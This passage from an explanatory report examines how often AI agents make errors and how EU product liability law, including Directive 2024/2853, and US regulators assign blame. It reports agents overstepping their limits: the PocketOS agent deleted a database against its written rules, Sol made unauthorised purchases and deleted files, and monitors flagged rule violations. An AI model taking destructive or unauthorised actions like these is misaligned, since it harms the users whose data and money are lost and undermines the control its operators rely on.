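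According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, a blog's summary of an Anthropic report, the final version of Claude Mythos attempted a destructive action in 0.3% of cases. It was less destructive than Claude Opus 4.6, the model that deleted PocketOS's database. The summary does not describe the cases, so the 0.3% cannot be compared directly with Sol's 2.9%.

### A 1% error rate over 100 steps

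People often argue that agents cannot do long tasks reliably because small errors compound. This argument assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Under those assumptions, if each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a 100-step task has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of success.

If errors are not independent, the same average error rate can produce far fewer failures. Suppose nine tasks out of ten are easy and the agent makes no errors on them, while the tenth is hard and it gets 10% of the steps wrong. The average is still 1% per step. Almost every hard task fails and all the others succeed, so the overall failure rate is about 10%, instead of the 63% expected if errors were independent. Real agents' results don't divide this neatly, as their low consistency shows, but some tasks are clearly much harder for them than others.

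The second assumption is further from the truth. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail with a probability of 20% by simulating faults such as a rejected login or a broken connection. Most models did nearly as well as they did without the faults, because they tried again or found another way. If the 20% applied to each tool call and every fault were fatal, an agent that needed ten calls would complete only about 11% of its tasks.

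Those faults were easy to notice, though, because a tool that fails usually returns an error message. By contrast, Lobstar Wilde had no sign that the 52 million tokens in its wallet were not the ones it had just bought. An agent's response to an error can also do damage, as when the PocketOS agent deleted the database while trying to recover from a failed login.

Other evidence also suggests that a 1% chance of a lasting error at each step is too pessimistic, at least for coding. Anthropic cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Suppose such a task consists of 300 one-minute steps, and a single lasting error makes it fail. With a 1% chance of such an error at each step, the model would succeed about 5% of the time. To succeed half the time, it would need a chance of only about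 0.23%. That rate is low both because the model avoids errors and because it fixes some of those it makes, and METR's tests had no real-world consequences.

Agents fail much less often when they can repair their errors. If an agent notices and repairs 90% of its errors, a 1% error rate falls to 0.1% per step, and a 100-step task fails 9.5% of the time. But an agent can't repair an irreversible action. If 0.8% of its steps are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, and it also gets 1% of those wrong, the chance of at least one irreversible mistake in 100 steps is about 0.8%, or one task in 125. A company that runs 1,000 such tasks a day would see about eight a day. The harm would depend on whether those mistakes were clumsy emails or deleted disks.

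So the compounding argument is a poor guide to how often agents fail, but it is useful for deciding where to put checks. If an agent can test its work every few steps, a fairly high error rate is tolerable on the steps it can undo. For the few steps it can't undo, it needs a much lower error rate or someone else's approval.

### Small mistakes and catastrophic ones

Agents make small mistakes far more often than severe ones, which contradicts another common claim, taken literally, that an agent, unlike a person, is as likely to make the worst possible mistake as a small one. In OpenAI's replay of its staff's coding tasks, the monitor flagged Astra at level 1 or 2 in 13.62% of tasks and at level 3 or above in 0.063%, a ratio of more than 200 to one. The ratio for Sol was roughly 140 to one. Most of the violations that Rabanser and colleagues found in the airline tasks were also minor or moderate,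 though this is a less precise measure.

However, both scales grade the type of behaviour, not the money lost, and a mistake of any given type can be almost any size. A stray mark in front of $2,500 on an invoice could make an agent pay $12,500 or $92,500, and nothing in the misreading makes the smaller error more likely. A clerk who typed the extra digit might notice the mistake at $92,500 because no invoice from that supplier had ever been so high. A narrower version of the claim is more plausible: people have a sense of scale that catches some of their largest errors, and an agent may lack it. Lobstar Wilde's transfer looks like an example.

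Even so, the difference is one of degree. Two Citigroup employees missed an obvious error when they let through a credit of $81 trillion. Agents also respond to the stakes when someone tells them what they are. Sol made far fewer unauthorised purchases when given the confirmation policy, which requires approval for purchases and certain messages. Without the policy, it was much more careful about destroying data than about spending money, which may reflect how much effort OpenAI had put into training it to avoid destructive actions.

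Direct comparisons between agents and people are scarce. Rabanser and colleagues compare models only with one another, and OpenAI gives no human score for its tests of destructive actions. The τ-bench benchmark accidentally provides one measure of human error. Reviewers found mistakes, such as a wrong answer in the marking key, in 24 of its original 50 airline tasks, so some agents lost marks for handling a customer correctly.

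In a 1983 handbook for the US nuclear regulator, Swain and Guttmann estimated that a human operator who ticks off each item on a long written checklist will omit a given item about 3 times in 1,000, and that a second person doing a routine check against written instructions will miss about one error in ten. Both figures are rough, because much of the handbook rests on expert judgement. They apply to careful work in a well-run plant, and the first covers only omissions.

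They are still enough for a comparison with the 1% agent, on the same assumption that errors are independent:

| Who does the 100 steps | Chance of an uncorrected error, no checker | With a checker who misses one error in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, 0.3% per step | 26% | 3% |
| Agent, 1% per step | 63% | 9.5% |

An agent with a checker is less likely to leave an error uncorrected than an operator without one. Replacing a checked employee with an unchecked agent would raise the chance of an uncorrected error from 3% to 63%, mostly because of the loss of the checker. The 1% is only an illustration. The checker's column probably understates the agent's chance of an uncorrected error, since an agent can take 100 steps in minutes and few people would read them all with the care that the handbook assumes.

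## How product liability law separates information from software

Who should pay for errors is a separate question from how often they occur. Product liability law does much to determine who pays when goods injure people. Long before AI agents existed, judges applying it had to decide whether wrong information can make a product defective, in cases about a mushroom guide, flight charts and a newspaper column.

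Whether something counts as a product matters because most products fall under strict liability. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. People harmed by wrong information usually have to prove carelessness, as Jake Moffatt did against Air Canada.

### The mushroom guide and the flight chart

In 1988 two mushroom hunters used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which of their finds were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the American publisher, arguing that the book misdescribed the deadliest species. Putnam had bought finished copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the text.

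The mushroom hunters' claims failed in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. The judges distinguished a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas and expression, which are not. They accepted that strict liability discourages some innovation in physical goods, but they were unwilling to discourage ideas in the same way, because authors who might have to pay for a reader's injury, however careful they had been, might not write at all. The hunters proposed limiting the rule to books that give instructions for dangerous activities, but the judges saw no workable way to separate such books from others. They also held that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts, so the negligence claim failed as well.

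The mushroom hunters had a better argument based on four cases between 1981 and 1985 (*Aetna*, *Saloomey*, *Brocklesby* and *Fluor*), in which American courts treated aeronautical charts as products. In *Fluor*, which concerned a navigation aid that omitted the highest ground around a landing site, the court rejected the idea that strict liability covers only things that are physically dangerous in themselves. The *Winter* judges explained this with the example of a compass, which can hurt its owner by exploding or by pointing the wrong way and leading the owner over a cliff.

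In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons, the Ninth Circuit classed aeronautical charts with compasses as "highly technical tools", and suggested that software might belong in the same category if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed". The court considered the mushroom guide in the case more like a book about how to use a compass.

This line does not separate tools that answer from tools that act. A chart and a compass only show something, and the pilot or walker acts on it. A calculator would fall on the same side as the compass, because it is designed to give one result for each calculation. A chatbot is harder to place, because its replies read like an encyclopedia even when people use them like an instrument.

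The distinction between the guide and the chart is also rather thin, since both depict natural features for people doing something dangerous. A better reason for it, though not the one the judges gave, may be that the guide's readers can check what it says. A pilot descending through cloud cannot compare the chart with the ground, while a mushroom hunter can consult a second book. By that reasoning, some chatbot answers would be treated like charts, including advice to stay inside during a fire alarm.

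### Horseradish for hours instead of minutes

The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result for a different reason. On 31 December 2016 an Austrian newspaper, the *Kronen-Zeitung*, advised readers with rheumatic pain to apply grated horseradish and leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. One reader left it on her ankle for about three hours, until a toxic skin reaction caused severe pain. She sued the publisher, and Austria's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the newspaper was a defective product under the EU's 1985 product liability law.

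A newspaper that printed harmful advice about horseradish was not a defective product, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). A defect has to lie in the product's own characteristics, and the advice was not about the newspaper itself. The judges classed the advice as a service, which the 1985 product liability law did not cover. 2TG's *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021), a note by a London barristers' chambers, explains that they also rejected the argument that the advice had become part of the physical newspaper. The reader could still sue on other grounds, such as carelessness.

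*Winter* protects the exchange of ideas, whereas *Krone* depends mainly on what a particular law covered. Legislators can change such a law, and the EU has since done so for software.

### What the new Directive covers

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) replaces the 1985 law for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Its preamble states that information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the content of e-books and media files or to "the mere source code of software". They also exclude free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

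The Directive covers some information because a product depends on it. For example, live traffic data can count as a component of a navigation system, and a file that controls a 3D printer is itself a product. A court can also find a smoke alarm defective if it fails to warn people, even though warning is all it does. The Directive therefore covers some tools that only give answers, as do the American chart cases.

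A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it, including foreseeable lapses of concentration. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer does not escape liability by printing "AI can make mistakes" below every reply. The preamble also makes a manufacturer responsible if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm.

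This test poses a problem for the rate view. The Directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, and the rarity of such explosions does not help the manufacturer. If an agent deletes the wrong folder once in a million sessions, its developer could argue that the public expects nothing safer. A court could still treat the deletion like the exploding bottle, although people may come to expect less of agents than of bottles.

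Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier in several ways:

- A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence as required, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.
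- The claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is difficult.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but they are nearly the opposite of the English presumption that a computer was working correctly. That presumption left postmasters to find bugs in a system they could not inspect.

A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. That defence would be hard to use for a tendency the developer had already disclosed. OpenAI, for example, described GPT-5.6 Sol's overreaching in a safety report before users complained about deleted files.

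### When lost data counts as damage

The Directive entitles people to compensation for injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data, but not for purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. Other laws may still provide a remedy for financial losses.

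The Directive also does not cover data used for professional purposes. According to the preamble, business property is excluded because the law is meant to protect natural persons, not companies, and professional data is excluded to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. A claim by PocketOS would have failed on both grounds, because it is a company and the database it lost was for business use.

The exclusion for professional use is stricter for data than for objects. Someone who uses a laptop for both work and family can claim for it if a defective charger burns it, but cannot claim for the data if an agent deletes a folder used for both. Some legal summaries get this wrong. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes data as covered unless people use it exclusively for professional purposes, but the preamble explicitly excludes mixed-use data.

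The concern about lawsuits is understandable, since one faulty update could damage the records of thousands of businesses. Large companies can also negotiate contracts and buy insurance against such losses. A self-employed plumber who keeps invoices and family pictures in the same folder may be unable to do either. The reason given for the exclusion is unrelated to how much the plumber has lost.

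### A wrong backup instruction and a deleted album

The difference between information and software matters most when two errors cause the same loss. For example, a couple keeps their family photographs on a laptop. In the first case, they ask an AI assistant whether their backup program copies the photo folder automatically. The assistant wrongly says yes, so they wipe the laptop and lose the photographs. In the second, they ask an AI agent to remove duplicates, and it deletes the originals too.

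In the first case, the company supplying the assistant would rely on *Krone*, because the couple received bad advice about another company's backup program, and information is not a product. Kosmo's *Schluss mit dem 500-Euro-Selbstbehalt*, an article on Austria's draft law, likewise explains that an incorrect chatbot answer is not enough for a claim. The product must also have a safety defect that causes a kind of damage the law covers.

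The couple would reply that answering questions is what the assistant's software does, whereas a newspaper is the same object whatever advice an editor prints in it. They would say that the answer came from running a product, and that they lost personal data because of it. This argument seems reasonable, but the result is uncertain because no court has yet applied the new Directive. The company could also argue that the couple should have looked for the copies before wiping the laptop. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the claimant was partly at fault.

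The second case is much easier because the agent is software and running it destroyed the data. When an agent deletes originals after being asked to remove duplicates, the malfunction is probably obvious enough for a court to presume a defect. The couple can claim compensation from the agent's manufacturer and, if a defective language model was a component, from the model's developer. Neither can exclude this liability in its terms of use, just as a US bank cannot contract out of Regulation E.

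What the couple receives depends on what they lost:

| What the agent does | Likely compensation under the Directive |
|---|---|
| Deletes the photographs, but the couple has a free backup | None for the data, because restoring it costs nothing |
| Deletes the photographs, and a specialist recovers them for €900 | €900 |
| Deletes the photographs permanently | Any financial loss, plus compensation for distress if national law allows it |
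| Deletes photographs that one partner also uses to sell prints | None for the data |
| Pays a €120 bill as €1,200 | None, because the couple lost only money |

The couple could receive less than €900 for the permanent loss of their family photographs, because the photographs have little market value. The law recognises the destruction of data as a kind of harm, but it does not necessarily award more compensation when the harm is harder to reverse.

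### Uneven adoption across Europe

EU countries have to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from that summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve countries had prepared draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no publicly known progress. In early November Eversheds Sutherland counted only Hungary and Croatia, though Reed Smith gives the date and number of Lithuania's act.

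Germany published its law on 27 October, which brings the total to at least four, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft as of 4 December. Austria had finished consulting on its draft, but the government had not put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

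These delays matter because a directive binds governments, so people generally cannot use one against a private company until their country has adopted it. Judges should still interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can. The couple might therefore have a clear claim in Germany and a much less certain one in Ireland.

Which rules apply also depends on when the software reached the market. An agent put on the market in July 2026 stays under the 1985 rules unless a later update changes it so substantially that the law treats it as a new product. Developers release models so often that agents may not stay under the old rules for long, but courts will have to decide which updates are substantial.

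People in Europe have to rely on national law rather than the Directive to claim for lost money and business data. The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. Jahangir's interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) discusses the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagree about bringing such rules back. In the UK, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software and AI systems should count as products, but its final report is not expected until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

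### The US regulator's refusal to blame the agent

The United States has no equivalent of the new Directive. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. Experts doubt that existing US law covers agents that go rogue, and Congress is drafting bills.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator, thinks existing law can deal with much of the harm AI agents cause. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he objected to descriptions of agents as independent actors with "wills and desires of their own", according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. He argued that when a tool carries out an order, people do not treat the tool as the problem,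 and suggested that the developers who instruct agents would be liable for the harm. He said that companies had sometimes described their systems as beyond human control, but that audit trails later showed the systems were following instructions.

That account does not fit every incident. Nobody told the PocketOS agent to delete a disk, and doing so went against its written rules. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, replies that the agent broke its rules but stayed within the access people had given it. This supports Ferguson's conclusion on different grounds. A company can be responsible for a dangerous product even if the product did something nobody asked for, so the conclusion does not depend on showing that every harmful action followed an instruction.

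"Developer" is also vague because, as Brinsa points out, one company may build the model, another may turn it into an agent, and a third may give it passwords. Ferguson has not argued that the first company should be liable for everything. In 2024, as an FTC commissioner, he dissented from the agency's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He objected to penalising a company merely because other people could misuse its product.

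Brinsa also notes that no rule, statute or court decision backs the Austin remarks. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan argues that consumer protection law covers what a company's agents do, but that criminal hacking laws may not. Ferguson's position is best read as a sign of how the FTC may act after the next incident, and it does not establish whom an injured customer should sue.

### When generated text becomes an action

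The Directive partly supports the view that an agent's actions differ from an assistant's answers. The couple has a clear claim if an agent deletes their photographs, but a doubtful one if an assistant's bad advice leads them to do it. However, the same rules would apply to an old backup program without AI that erased the folder, so they do not make agents' errors a separate category. Liability also does not depend on how severe the harm is. The mushroom hunters, who both needed liver transplants, recovered nothing from the publisher, while the couple could recover a €900 bill.

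The distinction between information and software is harder to apply to language models because an agent's action begins as text. A model asked to free up disk space might write a command that deletes the photo folder. If a chatbot shows the command and the user types it in, the company can call it information. An agent differs only in that someone has connected the model's output to the computer, so the same command runs directly and software has destroyed data.

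The Directive counts a 3D-printer file as a product, even though it is only data, because it directly controls a machine. A command that an agent runs works in much the same way, and nobody has a chance to question it first, so it seems sensible to treat it as a product too. *Winter*'s concern for free expression is also weak here, because making a company pay for the deletion would hardly discourage anyone from sharing ideas.

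The right outcome is less clear if the chatbot displays the command next to a "Run" button, and a user who cannot read the command clicks it and loses the photographs. Formally, the software gave advice and a person acted on it. If that were enough to avoid strict liability, a company could protect itself by adding a button, even if most users did not understand what they were approving.

A court could prevent this by treating the uninformed click as a foreseeable use of the product. But a company can also foresee that people will follow a chatbot's plain written advice without checking it, so the same reasoning could make the company strictly liable for a wrong backup instruction. The court would then have to explain why it treats a chatbot's answer differently from a newspaper's advice about horseradish.
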